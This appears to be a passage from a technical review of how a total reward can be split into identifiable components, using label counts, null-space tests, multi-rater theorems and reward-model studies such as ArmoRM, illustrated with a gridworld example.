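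Restricted heads need far fewer labels. If two heads have separate inputs and the data link all their values, the only remaining ambiguity is a constant that can be added to one head and subtracted from the other, and one label fixes it. $K$ such heads need $K-1$ labels, each on a different head. The careful robot's data fall into two unconnected parts, so it needs one label in each part.

In the grid, if the treasure head takes only the agent's and the treasure's cells as input, and the monster head only the agent's and the monster's, any function $c(x)$ of the agent's cell can be added to one head and subtracted from the other without changing the sum. One label in each cell fixes $c$, so 25 labels are enough. If both heads also take the agent's move as input, the number rises to 100. If instead a third head is added for energy use, with the agent's cell and move as input, the number rises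 from 25 to 50, because two of the three heads must then be labeled in every cell.

The location of the labels matters as much as their number. For example, a hundred labels taken with the agent in the top left corner still leave 24 free numbers. We can check whether a proposed set of labels is enough before collecting it. We start with the matrix from the earlier section, which has one row for each combination of inputs in the data and one column for each head output. For each label, we add a row with a 1 in the column of the labelled output and 0 elsewhere. The labels are enough if and only if the rank of the extended matrix equals the number of outputs. The grid has 1,250 outputs, and the totals alone give a rank of 1,225.

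All 25 labels can be zeros. A designer who knows that the treasure component is 0 whenever the agent is not on the treasure already has one label for every cell, without measuring anything.

Experiments can sometimes produce labels. If a simulator can run the grid without the monster, the total it returns is the treasure component, provided that removing the monster doesn't change that component. If the designer gives extra reward for treasure collected near a monster, the measured component will be too low.

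An error in a label spreads to every output that the label determines. If the label in one cell is 0.5 too high, the treasure head is 0.5 too high in that cell wherever the treasure is, and the monster head is 0.5 too low. Averaging four labels in each cell, or 100 in all, would halve the typical random error, but it wouldn't help if the labeller were consistently too generous in some cells.

### Models trained on partial labels

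Most recent work with incomplete component labels concerns reward models for language models, where the components are qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained the 19 heads of a model called ArmoRM by regression on ratings from eight data sets. Each head is a linear function of the features that a language model computes for a prompt and response. A second network then learns how much weight to give each head for a given prompt, using data that show only which of two responses people preferred.

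The heads were frozen before the comparisons were used, so the ratings alone determined the heads. Comparisons of whole responses depend only on the weighted sum, so they could have moved score from one head to another if the heads had still been learning.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses. The ordinary reward model that supplied its features scored 83.6. This is evidence about the weighted sum, because RewardBench doesn't compare individual heads with ratings. Most ratings rose with response length, so the researchers also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head from each of the other heads, chosen to make the correlation with verbosity zero. This moves the heads away from their labels. If longer answers really are more helpful on average, the adjusted helpfulness head no longer measures the quality that people rated.

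The same collection of ratings has about 569,000 examples, and each example has ratings for only some of the 19 attributes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, handle the gaps with a mask $\mathbf{m}$, a list of ones and zeros that marks the rated attributes. Their model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has a list of 19 scores. During training it predicts the noise $\epsilon$ that the researchers added to the true ratings, and the loss is

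$$\frac{1}{\|\mathbf{m}\|_1}\big\|\mathbf{m}\odot(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the prediction, $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry and $\|\mathbf{m}\|_1$ is the number of rated attributes. A response with ratings for three attributes therefore corrects only three outputs. The model has to learn the other 16 from other responses, and if an attribute has ratings only for programming questions, no data determine its score for a poem. Subtraction can't fill the gaps either, because the loss doesn't require the ratings to add up to a known total.

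Ratings also vary between annotators, who agreed with one another only about 63% of the time on one widely used set of comparisons. This is why the model outputs a distribution of scores. For components that people judge, a single label is one draw from such a distribution, and even many labels can recover only the distribution.

A second version of the model learns from comparisons alone. Without ratings to train on, the researchers gave the preferred response a target of 0.5 and the rejected one −0.5. These targets are a normalisation, so a response that barely wins gets the same 0.5 as one that is far better. A response that wins one comparison and loses another gets both targets.

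Ratings are scarcer than comparisons. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on both at once. One linear head learns a single score from comparisons, and a set of attribute heads learns from ratings. All the heads use the same features, so the comparisons can improve the features for the attribute heads too. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

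Their first theorem concerns what the single score $r_s$ implies about the attributes. Suppose the features are bounded and vary in every direction, the comparison and rating data are positively related on average, and both kinds of head reach their best fit. Then the average $r_m$ of the attribute heads satisfies

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\,r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

for every prompt $x$ and response $y$, with constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ that depend on the data. If $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, a single score of 6 guarantees an average of at least 2. With five attributes, the average is 2 if every attribute scores 2, and also if one scores 10 and the rest score 0. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain individual components, and whatever the model knows about them comes from the ratings. Nor does a higher single score guarantee a higher average, since it raises only the lower bound.

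### Comparisons of one component

People may find it easier to say which of two situations is safer than to rate the safety of each, but comparisons contain less information than ratings. The ArmoRM paper notes that turning ratings into comparisons treats a pair rated 1 and 5 the same as a pair rated 2 and 3.

Suppose a judge makes the kind of noisy comparisons described earlier between single-step values of one component, and we know $\beta$, which measures the judge's accuracy. If the comparisons link all inputs, the answers determine that component up to a constant offset. With two heads, subtracting it from the total gives the other component up to the opposite offset. With unrestricted heads in the grid, this takes 15,624 pairs of states, one fewer than the number of labels.

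For the restricted heads, 24 pairs are enough if each pair compares the treasure component in two different agent cells and the pairs together connect all 25 cells. One label then fixes the remaining constant. Comparing two states with the agent in the same cell doesn't help recover the components, because the totals already show that the treasure head must output 2 more when the treasure is in that cell. But it can reveal $\beta$ if $\beta$ is unknown, because the true difference is known.

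This assumes that the judge is equally careful about every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets the judge's attention vary. In its model, the log-odds $\ell_{ij}$ of choosing $i$ over $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij},$$

where $v$ is the reward, $\beta_{ij} \ge 0$ is the judge's attention to this pair and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency that doesn't depend on the rewards. Any rewards and any attention levels fit the data if we set each default to $\ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$. Log-odds of 2 could come from a reward difference of 2, full attention ($\beta_{ij} = 1$) and no default, or from a difference of −1, full attention and a default of 3.

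Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because log-odds of 2 fit both a difference of 0.5 with an attention of 4 and a difference of 20 with an attention of 0.1. The comparisons therefore show only which value is larger. According to the paper, more comparisons, a larger network or a Bayesian prior can't resolve this on their own. For component comparisons, the practical remedy is to mix in a few pairs whose true difference is known.

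### Several totals with known weights

We may be able to observe a second total that weights the components differently, instead of labelling a component. For example, an engineer might rerun a simulated step with a heavier safety penalty. Let $T_j = \sum_i w_{ji}R_i$ be the $j$-th total, and let $W$ be the matrix of weights $w_{ji}$, with one row per total. The totals determine all $K$ components at an input if and only if $W$ has rank $K$.

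For example, suppose the totals in one state are 0 with weights (1, 1) on treasure and monster, and −2 with weights (1, 2). Subtracting the first total from the second gives a monster component of −2, so the treasure component is 2. If the second weights were (2, 2) instead, the second total would add no information, because it would always be twice the first.

Totals with weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3) don't determine three components, because adding 1 to the first and third and subtracting 2 from the second changes neither total. Some components may still be identifiable when the rank of $W$ is too low to recover all of them. With weights (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1), the difference between the totals is the first component, but only the sum of the other two can be recovered. In general, a component is identifiable if some linear combination of the rows of $W$ has a 1 in its column and zeros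 elsewhere.

A component label is a weighted total with weights such as (1, 0), so extra totals follow the same counting rules as labels. Unrestricted heads need a second total in every state, while the restricted heads in the grid need one for each agent cell. If the second total gives treasure weight 1 and monster weight 2, moving $c(x)$ from the monster head to the treasure head changes that total by $c(x) - 2c(x) = -c(x)$, so observing it once determines $c(x)$.

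Engineers often change reward weights during a project, as MacGlashan and colleagues did with their walking robot, so old logs may contain totals computed under different weights. But the logs need to cover the same states under those weights. If the robot mostly stood still under one weight and mostly walked under the other, few states would have both totals, and the totals would not determine the outputs of unrestricted heads in the rest.

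Similar weights also make the answer very sensitive to noise. Suppose each total has independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With weights (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), the estimates are

$$\hat{R}_{\text{monster}} = 10(T_2 - T_1), \qquad \hat{R}_{\text{treasure}} = 11T_1 - 10T_2.$$

The treasure estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{11^2 + 10^2}\,\sigma \approx 14.9\sigma$, about 15 times the noise of one total. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the typical error is about 1.5, while the treasure reward is only 2. Each measurement would have to be repeated about 221 times to reduce the error to the noise of one total. The table gives the noise for other choices of the second total.

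| Weights of the second total | Noise in treasure estimate | Noise in monster estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | $0.7\sigma$ | $0.7\sigma$ |
| (1, 0), a treasure label | $1.0\sigma$ | $1.4\sigma$ |
| (1, 2) | $2.2\sigma$ | $1.4\sigma$ |
| (1, 1.1) | $14.9\sigma$ | $14.1\sigma$ |

Small mistakes in the weights grow in the same way. If the engineer believes the second monster weight is 1.1 but it is actually 1.12, the totals in the state with both objects are 0 and −0.24. The formulas then give 2.4 for the treasure and −2.4 for the monster, an error of 20%.

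### Several totals with unknown weights

People who score the same situations rarely know their own weights. Suppose rater $j$'s total is still $\sum_i w_{ji}R_i$, but only the totals are observed. The totals then don't determine the components, because we can mix the components by any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the weights, as with *LOD*'s hidden objectives. If two raters have weights (1, 1) and (1, 2), a model could fit every total perfectly by using each rater's total as a head. The second head would then mix both components, giving 2 for the treasure and −4 for the monster.

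This is still a large improvement on a single total. If the raters' weights and the components both vary enough, the components are determined up to a $K \times K$ matrix. For two components that leaves four unknown numbers, compared with 15,625 for two unrestricted heads. Knowing that one rater weights both components by 1 reduces the four unknowns to two, $a$ and $b$, and the heads must then be $aR_{\text{treasure}} + bR_{\text{monster}}$ and $(1-a)R_{\text{treasure}} + (1-b)R_{\text{monster}}$. A treasure label of 2 when the agent is on the treasure alone shows that $a = 1$, and a treasure label of 0 when it is on the monster alone shows that $b = 0$. These two labels are enough to recover both components, whereas unrestricted heads would need 15,625.

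The weights can also vary over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, recover a changing reward from optimal policies or demonstrations. They assume either that the reward changes rarely or that it is always a weighted sum of a few features. In the second case, a table of rewards with one row per time step has low rank, so they look for the lowest-rank table that fits the behaviour. Even the correct table would determine the features only up to an invertible matrix, because it contains only their weighted sums.

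Knowing that the weights can't be negative may reduce this freedom. A related theorem concerns hidden actions instead of rewards. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, considers recordings that show which person was acting but not what they did. For each person, the probabilities of what happens next in a given situation are a mixture of the probabilities under each possible action, weighted by how often that person takes that action.

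If the weights and effects were not probabilities, they would again be determined only up to an invertible matrix. Schur proves that, because they are probabilities, the actions are identifiable up to their order, provided that people's habits differ enough for their mixtures to spread widely. Among the solutions that fit, the method picks the one whose action effects are least spread out. The order could differ between situations, but one order holds throughout if the effects change continuously over a connected space and never coincide. A few labelled actions then determine that order. The theorem does not transfer directly to rewards, because a reward component need not be a probability, but it shows how much non-negative weights can help identification when they vary widely.

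### When each rater cares about only a few components

Sparse weights, with many zeros, can also rule out mixing by an invertible matrix. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu et al., 2022) studies many prediction tasks that share hidden features, where each task uses only some of them. Here the features are reward components and each task is a rater. If a model mixes the components, a rater who cares about only one of them may need several nonzero weights. For example, if the heads are $R_{\text{treasure}} + R_{\text{monster}}$ and $R_{\text{monster}}$, a rater who cares only about treasure has weights of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

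Their theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and a continuous model. If the model fits every task perfectly and uses no more features per task than the truth does, it recovers each feature except for order and scale. It doesn't require the features to be independent of one another. The other assumptions are:

- The distribution of the observed scores reveals the weighted sums, as it does when the noise is normal.
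- The features vary enough across inputs, and the weights across tasks, that neither is confined to a lower-dimensional space. These conditions alone leave an invertible matrix free.
- Among the tasks that use a given set of features, the weights do not keep falling into a fixed proportion.
- For each feature, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others.

With two components, the last condition requires some raters who care only about treasure and others who care only about the monster, so each component must be observable alone, up to scale. With three components, it is enough for some raters to care only about progress and safety, others only about safety and energy, and others only about progress and energy.

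The condition on proportions rules out heads that are sums of components. If every rater in these three groups weighted both of their components equally, a model could use the three sums, such as progress plus safety, as its heads. Each rater would then need only one nonzero weight instead of two, so the wrong heads would give sparser weights than the true ones. If the raters in a group weight their two components in proportions that differ from rater to rater, the wrong heads need three nonzero weights for nearly every rater, which exceeds the sparsity limit.

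Lachapelle and colleagues tested a practical version that replaces the limit on the number of nonzero weights with a penalty on the weights' absolute size. They used pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, with tasks whose scores were sparse weighted sums of properties of the picture. The method recovered the properties even when they were strongly correlated, while a rival method that assumes independence did badly. The penalty had to be the right strength, and they warn that testing predictions on held-out data can't select it, because different mixtures of the properties predict equally well.

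For rewards, also observing the unweighted total fixes the scale, because the components must then add up to it with weights of 1. Labels can show which component is which. But the theorem has no term for a rater's personal baseline. If some raters score higher overall by unknown amounts, we can add a constant to any component and subtract that constant, multiplied by each rater's weight, from the rater's baseline without changing the scores. The constant offsets are then undetermined again. Raters must also agree on what each component means. If two people mean different things by safety, their scores contain two safety components.

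### Identifiability theorems for reward models

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) adapts this argument to human raters of language model responses. The goal is to separate the factors that people should reward from spurious ones, such as length. In the paper's model, each rater's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden factors, plus noise. The theorem keeps the earlier assumptions about variation but drops the last one on the list, about which features each group of tasks uses. Its conclusion is weaker, because it identifies only the factors that all raters use, and only as a group. If every rater cares about both accuracy and clarity, the theorem can separate these two from everything else but not from each other.

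The paper adds two conditions to ensure that the shared group is exactly the factors that should matter. Every rater must use all of those factors, and no spurious factor may be common to all raters. The second condition is strong, because if every rater liked longer answers, that liking would count as a genuine preference. The paper acknowledges that such a spurious factor can't be told apart from a real one. The variation assumption also requires at least as many raters with linearly independent weights as there are hidden factors, because each rater's reward reveals only one combination of the factors.

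Another theorem in the paper applies when the spurious attribute, such as response length, is observed. It assumes that the text is an invertible function of the hidden factors, and that the probability of every event involving the spurious factors changes with the observed attribute. The factors that are independent of the attribute are then identifiable as a group. The paper's experiments cover this case but not the one with several raters, so only the proof supports that result.

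*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, whose adversarial term the previous section described, supports a similar separation with experiments. In one experiment, the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. On test data from the same source, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, while the paper reports a drop of only 1.7 points for its own model. The phrase helped predict which response was preferred, so the comparisons alone would favour a model that used it. The constraints the researchers imposed on their model made it rely less on the phrase.

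Rewards may be recoverable even when the data don't identify the rater or agent. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) studies unlabelled trajectories from a population whose members have different rewards and choose actions with different amounts of randomness. It proves that, with $K$ possible rewards and $H$ levels of randomness, the trajectories determine the rewards, the randomness levels, how common each pairing is and the values of $K$ and $H$, all up to relabelling. The proof assumes that the environment is known, every state can be reached from every other, and the rewards are linear in known features. For $|S|$ states, trajectories of at least $2KH|S| - 1$ steps are long enough. A grid of 25 states with two rewards and two levels of randomness gives a length of 199 steps. The method found four reward classes and three randomness levels in 140 migration records from 79 white storks.

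In this theorem, each stork follows one of several rewards, whereas the components of a summed reward all apply at once. The theorem could still recover several totals if agents in a population weight the same components differently. But each total would be known only up to shaping and scale, because the theorem requires rewards that average zero over the actions in each state and have a fixed overall size. Splitting these totals into components would again raise the problem of unknown weights.

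### Known ranges and known values

Sometimes the designer knows how large each component can be but not its value in any particular state. Suppose component $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, and the total is $r$. The other components add up to at least $\sum_{j\neq i} l_j$ and at most $\sum_{j\neq i} u_j$, so

$$\max\Big(l_i,\; r - \sum_{j \neq i} u_j\Big) \;\le\; R_i \;\le\; \min\Big(u_i,\; r - \sum_{j \neq i} l_j\Big).$$

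Suppose the treasure component in the grid lies between 0 and 2 and the monster component between −2 and 0. The treasure component must then be 2 when the total is 2, and 0 when the total is −2. These bounds therefore determine both components in the 1,200 states where the total isn't zero. In the other 14,425 states, the treasure component can be anything from 0 to 2, with the monster component equal to its negative.

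If the heads are also restricted, the same ranges determine the components without any component labels. In each cell the treasure head outputs $c(x)$ without the treasure and $2 + c(x)$ with it, and both numbers fit between 0 and 2 only if $c(x) = 0$. Knowing only that the treasure component is never negative and the monster component is never positive still allows any $c(x) \ge 0$, so the treasure head could be 5 too high everywhere and the monster head 5 too low.

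Knowing the exact values that each component can take is more useful still, but the values have to produce different sums. In the grid they don't, because 2 and −2 cancel when the agent meets both objects. If the treasure is worth 3 instead, every total has one explanation:

| The agent meets | Total with treasure 2, monster −2 | Total with treasure 3, monster −2 |
|---|---|---|
| The treasure only | 2 | 3 |
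| The monster only | −2 | −2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With treasure worth 3, we can work out both components from the total in every state, even if the heads see everything. We don't need to know the sizes in advance, only that each component is either 0 or its own fixed number. The observed totals are −2, 0, 1 and 3, and only sizes 3 and −2 produce all four. We still need other information to tell which of the two is the treasure.

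A designer who can choose the rewards could make the total decodable. For $K$ on-or-off components, all $2^K$ combinations must have different sums. Sizes of 1, 2, 4 and so on guarantee this, but 1, 2 and 3 do not because 1 + 2 = 3. With noise, the sums must also be far enough apart to distinguish. If treasure is worth 3 and a monster −2, the closest totals differ by 1, so the correct total is still the nearest one when errors are smaller than 0.5. A treasure worth 2.01 would also give the four cases different totals, but an error of 0.005 could then confuse meeting both objects with meeting neither. The method also fails if a component varies continuously, such as a bonus for speed, because its values can fill the gaps between the sums.

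The table assumes that the total is known at every input and that the added information is free of noise unless stated.

| Added information | What it fixes | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for $K-1$ components at every input | All components | Nothing |
| One label, two unrestricted heads | Both components at that input | The split at every other input |
| One label, two heads with separate inputs and linked data | Both components | Nothing |
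| One label per agent cell in the grid, restricted heads | Both components | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of one component that link all inputs, two heads, $\beta$ known | Both components up to a constant | One constant offset |
| The same comparisons, with attention that varies by pair | The order of the two values in each pair, if there are no defaults | The sizes of the differences |
| Totals with known weights of rank $K$ at an input | All components at that input | The split at inputs without these totals |
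| Enough totals with unknown weights | The components up to mixing | An invertible $K \times K$ matrix, smaller if some weights are known |
| The same, with sparse and varied weights | Each component up to order and scale | The order only, since the plain total fixes the scale |
| Raters who all use one group of factors, with varied linear weights | That group as a whole | Any mixing within the group, and the factors outside it |
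| Known ranges, unrestricted heads | An interval for each component, a single value at the extremes | The position within the interval |
| Known values whose sums all differ | All components | Nothing |

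## How can one test whether a trained model's components are determined?

The results so far assume that we know exactly which inputs each head receives and which input values occur. Someone with a trained model and a log file usually doesn't know all of this, but can still test whether the model's components are determined. The test can be exact for simple heads but must be approximate for neural networks.

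### Heads that are tables or linear functions

If each head is a table of numbers, the predicted totals are $A\theta$, where $\theta$ lists every head output and $A$ is the matrix from earlier sections, with one row per observation and one column per output. If a vector $v$ satisfies $Av = 0$, adding any multiple of $v$ to $\theta$ leaves every predicted total unchanged. These vectors form the null space of $A$, and each independent one is a combination of head outputs that the data do not determine.

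Suppose the careful robot has a progress head for two speeds and a safety head for two types of ground. It drives once in each combination and collects −2 (slow on ice), 1 (slow on road), 0 (fast on ice) and 3 (fast on road). With columns in the order slow, fast, ice, road, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $Av = 0$, the ice and road entries of $v$ both equal minus the slow entry and minus the fast entry. The only solutions are therefore multiples of $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, the constant offset.

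The null space also shows whether a particular quantity is determined. The quantity can be written as $c \cdot \theta$. For example, $c = (-1, 1, 0, 0)$ gives the progress gained by driving fast instead of slowly. If $c \cdot v = 0$ for every null vector $v$, all the splits that fit give the same value. Otherwise, moving $\theta$ along a null vector with $c \cdot v \neq 0$ changes the quantity without changing any total.

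If the robot's four drives had been two slow ones on ice and two fast ones on the road, the null space would be spanned by two independent vectors, $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, -1)$.

| Quantity | $c$ | Determined by one drive in each combination? | Determined by two drives in each of two combinations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for slow on ice | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Total for fast on ice | (0, 1, 1, 0) | Yes | No |
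| Progress gained by driving fast | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | Yes | No |
| Fast on ice minus slow on road, safety weight doubled | (−1, 1, 2, −2) | Yes | No |
| Progress reward for driving fast | (0, 1, 0, 0) | No | No |

For linear heads, $A$ has one column per weight. A null vector may therefore change the weights without changing any head's output, for example when one head receives the same feature twice. Multiplying each head's features by its part of the vector shows whether that head's output changes.

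Some directions are almost null, so changing the weights along them barely changes the predicted totals. Suppose an energy head is $a$ times the speed and a noise head is $b$ times the loudness, and four readings have speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and loudness of 1, 2, 3 and 4.1. The matrix has full rank, so both weights are formally determined. But if $a$ is 5 too high and $b$ is 5 too low, the first three predictions are exact and the fourth is off by only 0.5. A singular value decomposition finds such directions and gives the size of the change in the predicted totals for a step of length 1 along each one. The two singular values here are about 7.8 and 0.05. A value of 0 would mean a null direction, and a value as small as 0.05 means that modest noise in the rewards could hide a large error in the weights.

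### Pushing a neural head up and down

A neural network's predictions are not linear in its weights, so this calculation does not apply directly. Instead, one can train the network towards a different split and see how far it gets. Choose a head $i$, an input $x$, a reference input $x_0$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Then continue training with the loss

$$L(\theta) - \mu\big[g_i(x) - g_i(x_0)\big],$$

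where $L$ is the mean squared error of the total. This pushes the head up at $x$. Adjust $\mu$ so that $L$ rises by no more than $\varepsilon$, then repeat from the same starting weights with the sign of $\mu$ reversed. The gap between the two results estimates how undetermined the head is at $x$. The reference input is there because a constant offset would otherwise let the head move without limit. One can also push whatever quantity someone plans to use, such as the difference between two actions.

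The test adapts a method for models with a single output. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, define the viable prediction range as the lowest and highest risks that near-optimal models assign to a case. In their example, two classifiers have almost the same log-loss, 0.41 and 0.42, but one gives a case a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%. They estimate the range by retraining the model with its prediction for that case forced above or below a series of values, then keeping the near-optimal models. They develop this method for convex problems such as logistic regression, where an optimiser can find the best model under each constraint. Even then, the estimated range can be too narrow because it covers only the models they trained.

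The tolerance strongly affects the result. In the 5×5 grid, each restricted head sees only the agent and its own object, so each output of the treasure head affects 25 of the 15,625 states. Raising one output alone by 2.5 adds $2.5^2 \times 25/15{,}625 = 0.01$ to the mean squared error. The totals determine exactly how this output compares with the others in the same agent cell, but a tolerance of 0.01 would still allow it to change by 2.5, which is more than the true treasure reward of 2.

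Repeating the test with smaller tolerances distinguishes weakly determined outputs from undetermined ones. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the same change could be at most 0.25. But moving a function $c(x)$ of the agent's cell from one head to the other adds no error, so a gap between two agent cells would not shrink with the tolerance.

A large gap at a tiny tolerance is strong evidence that the components are not determined, because the test produces two models that anyone can check. A small gap is weaker evidence that they are determined than an empty null space is. The null-space calculation covers every split the heads can represent at every input, whereas the refit covers one head at one input and only the splits that training reached. Training may stop too soon or miss a split that requires both heads to change at many inputs together, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap.

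A control shows whether the test can detect ambiguity. It applies the test to a copy of the model in which both heads receive every input, where the true gap is unlimited. If the test finds only a small gap there, a small gap in the original model is not evidence that its components are determined.

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) describes an approximation that takes less computation and needs no retraining. When a network fits its training data exactly, moving its weights in a direction where the squared error has no curvature leaves its predictions on those data unchanged to first order. These flat directions play the role of null vectors. The method takes the gradient of a prediction with respect to the weights and measures the part that lies in the flat directions. To apply it to a reward component, one would use the gradient of that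 component's head instead of the gradient of the total.

On four data sets, this score's correlation with the spread of predictions across 20 networks trained from different random seeds was between 0.50 and 0.87. The user must choose the curvature below which the model counts as flat, and setting this threshold too high makes well-determined outputs look undetermined. The method also examines only models close to the trained one, so it can miss a very different split that fits equally well.

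### Comparing retrained models

A simpler check is to train the model several times and compare the heads, allowing for shifts that the total does not determine. Suppose one run's treasure head outputs 3 in a corner cell without the treasure and 5 with it, while another run's outputs 0 and 2. Subtracting the head's average within each agent cell gives −0.08 and 1.92 in both runs. Subtracting each head's overall mean may not make the runs match, because the shift can differ from cell to cell. If the heads differ by potential shaping, one can compare differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state.

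This alignment should remove only the shifts that do not matter for the intended use. An agent that maximises the treasure head alone would respond to $c(x)$, so the two runs differ for that purpose, and the unaligned difference is the one to report.

If two runs fit the total equally well but differ after alignment, the data do not determine the split. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the split is determined. For example, a model might store a separate number for each head in each state, with random starting values that have a standard deviation of 0.01. Gradient descent preserves the difference between the heads, as shown earlier, so it ends near the half-and-half split. When the agent is on the treasure alone, the treasure head outputs 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.007 across seeds. A hundred seeds would agree closely on 1, although the true value is 2.

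Neural networks can also make similar predictions where they have no training data. Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on points from a noisy sine curve, with a gap in the middle. The networks' predictions were more alike inside the gap than beyond the ends of the data.

A constraint can also make training runs agree. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (*Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, 2022) fitted data generated from $x_1^2 - 2x_2 + \cos(3x_1)\sin(5x_2)$ with a model that had a term for each variable and one for the pair. Nine runs with different random seeds reached three different solutions. In the solution they plotted, the pair term had absorbed part of the effects of the single variables. When they imposed the mean-zero condition of the functional ANOVA expansion, all nine runs converged to the same solution, and its terms matched the true ones apart from a constant.

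The match depends on the choice of formula. The average of $\cos(3x_1)$ over the range of $x_1$ is only about 0.05, so the true pair term almost satisfies the constraint. If the pair term had been $(2 + \cos(3x_1))\sin(5x_2)$, the constraint would have moved about $2\sin(5x_2)$ into the term for $x_2$. Different seeds could then have produced terms that matched each other just as well but differed from those in the formula.

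A stricter comparison of runs varies more than the seed. It can start the heads at 5 and −5 instead of near 0, change the architecture and the optimiser, or start from a wrong split that already fits the total. In the last case, if the loss contains only the error of the total, its gradient is zero and the heads stay where they are, which shows that the total does not determine the split. If an extra loss term pulls the heads back to the usual split, that term is responsible for the agreement between runs.

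### How far separately fitted additive models agree

In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) compared four ways of fitting an additive model to California house prices, using eight features of 20,433 districts. The first used a separate subnetwork for each feature. The second, backfitting, repeatedly refitted each feature's network to whatever the others left unexplained. The third trained a single shared network and evaluated it one feature at a time, with the others held at their averages. The fourth combined many decision trees that each split on one feature. Their mean squared test errors ranged from 0.338 to 0.388, compared with 0.282 for a network that could also use interactions between features.

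After centring, the four sets of curves agreed closely where there was plenty of data, even for latitude and longitude, whose curves have several peaks. They diverged in the tails, where data was sparse, such as for districts with extreme average numbers of rooms. The evidence is a plot of the overlaid curves, with no numerical measure of agreement.

Agreement between such different procedures is better evidence than agreement between seeds of one network, but Di Cecco cautions that correlated inputs weaken it. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so much of one feature's effect can move to the other through concurvity. Di Cecco attributes the agreement to a shared preference for smooth functions as much as to the data. Concurvity also weakens the paper's practical rule that, if two procedures disagree where data are dense, at least one has not converged.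 Both could have converged to different splits that fit almost equally well.

Other studies measure how stable the components are when the same kind of model is refitted. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Park and colleagues fitted each additive network to ten resampled training sets. For each term and input, they divided the sum of the ten outputs' squared deviations from their mean by the sum of the squared outputs. This score is 0 if the fits are identical and averages about 0.9 if they are unrelated. With one term per variable, their constrained network scored 0.012 on the California data, compared with 0.045 for an ordinary neural additive model. It was the most stable model on eight of the nine data sets. Because the training data also changed between fits, the scores reflect both sampling noise and any ambiguity in how the sum is split into terms.

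*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) reports stability scores for networks with pairwise terms on seven data sets, where lower scores mean greater stability. The unconstrained network scored between 0.56 and 0.79. It was less stable than the constrained network on six data sets and slightly more stable on customer churn (0.730 compared with 0.755). A Bayesian version of the constrained network was the most stable on five of the seven. Absolute scores are not comparable between this paper and Park and colleagues' earlier one. On the abalone data, for example, the unconstrained pairwise network scored 0.770 in this paper and 0.047 in theirs.

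Even a constrained network can give a misleading component. Park and colleagues trained one to predict gender from features of face photographs, such as whether the person was wearing lipstick. They fitted it with and without a rule that lipstick could only lower the predicted chance of being male. The two fits had similar accuracy but quite different curves, and the paper warns that a fit without the rule can give the opposite of the expected effect.

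### Checking against held-out component labels

One can check each head directly against component labels kept out of training. Correlation between a head and its labels is a poor score because it does not detect constant offsets.

A test on randomly sampled held-out labels can still make the heads look more accurate than they are. Suppose both heads are right in every state of the grid except the 25 in which the agent meets the treasure and the monster together, where both output 0. The treasure head's mean squared error over all states is $25 \times 4/15{,}625 = 0.0064$, compared with 0.16 for a head that always outputs 0. A random sample of 1,000 labelled states would miss all 25 about one time in five, and the heads would then have zero measured error. Reporting the error separately for each kind of situation would show that the sample contained none of these states.

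Each held-out label is more informative with the restricted heads, because they leave only one number per agent cell undetermined. If the true components obey the same restrictions and the heads fit every total, one correct label confirms both heads throughout its agent cell, but not in the other 24.

Holding out whole cells instead of random states gives an estimate of how the heads will do in cells without labels. If 20 of the 25 cells have labels, one could train on 15 of them, test on the other five, and rotate the groups. A low error would show that the network extrapolates well between labelled cells, but it would be good evidence about the five unlabelled cells only if they resemble the labelled ones.

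Labels are not scarce in simulated data, because the true terms are known everywhere. Park and colleagues generated outcomes from three formulas and tested whether the size of each fitted term showed if the formula contained it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their constrained network scored between 0.943 and 1.000, and two unconstrained networks scored between 0.311 and 0.522. The test does not check whether the terms' values are right.

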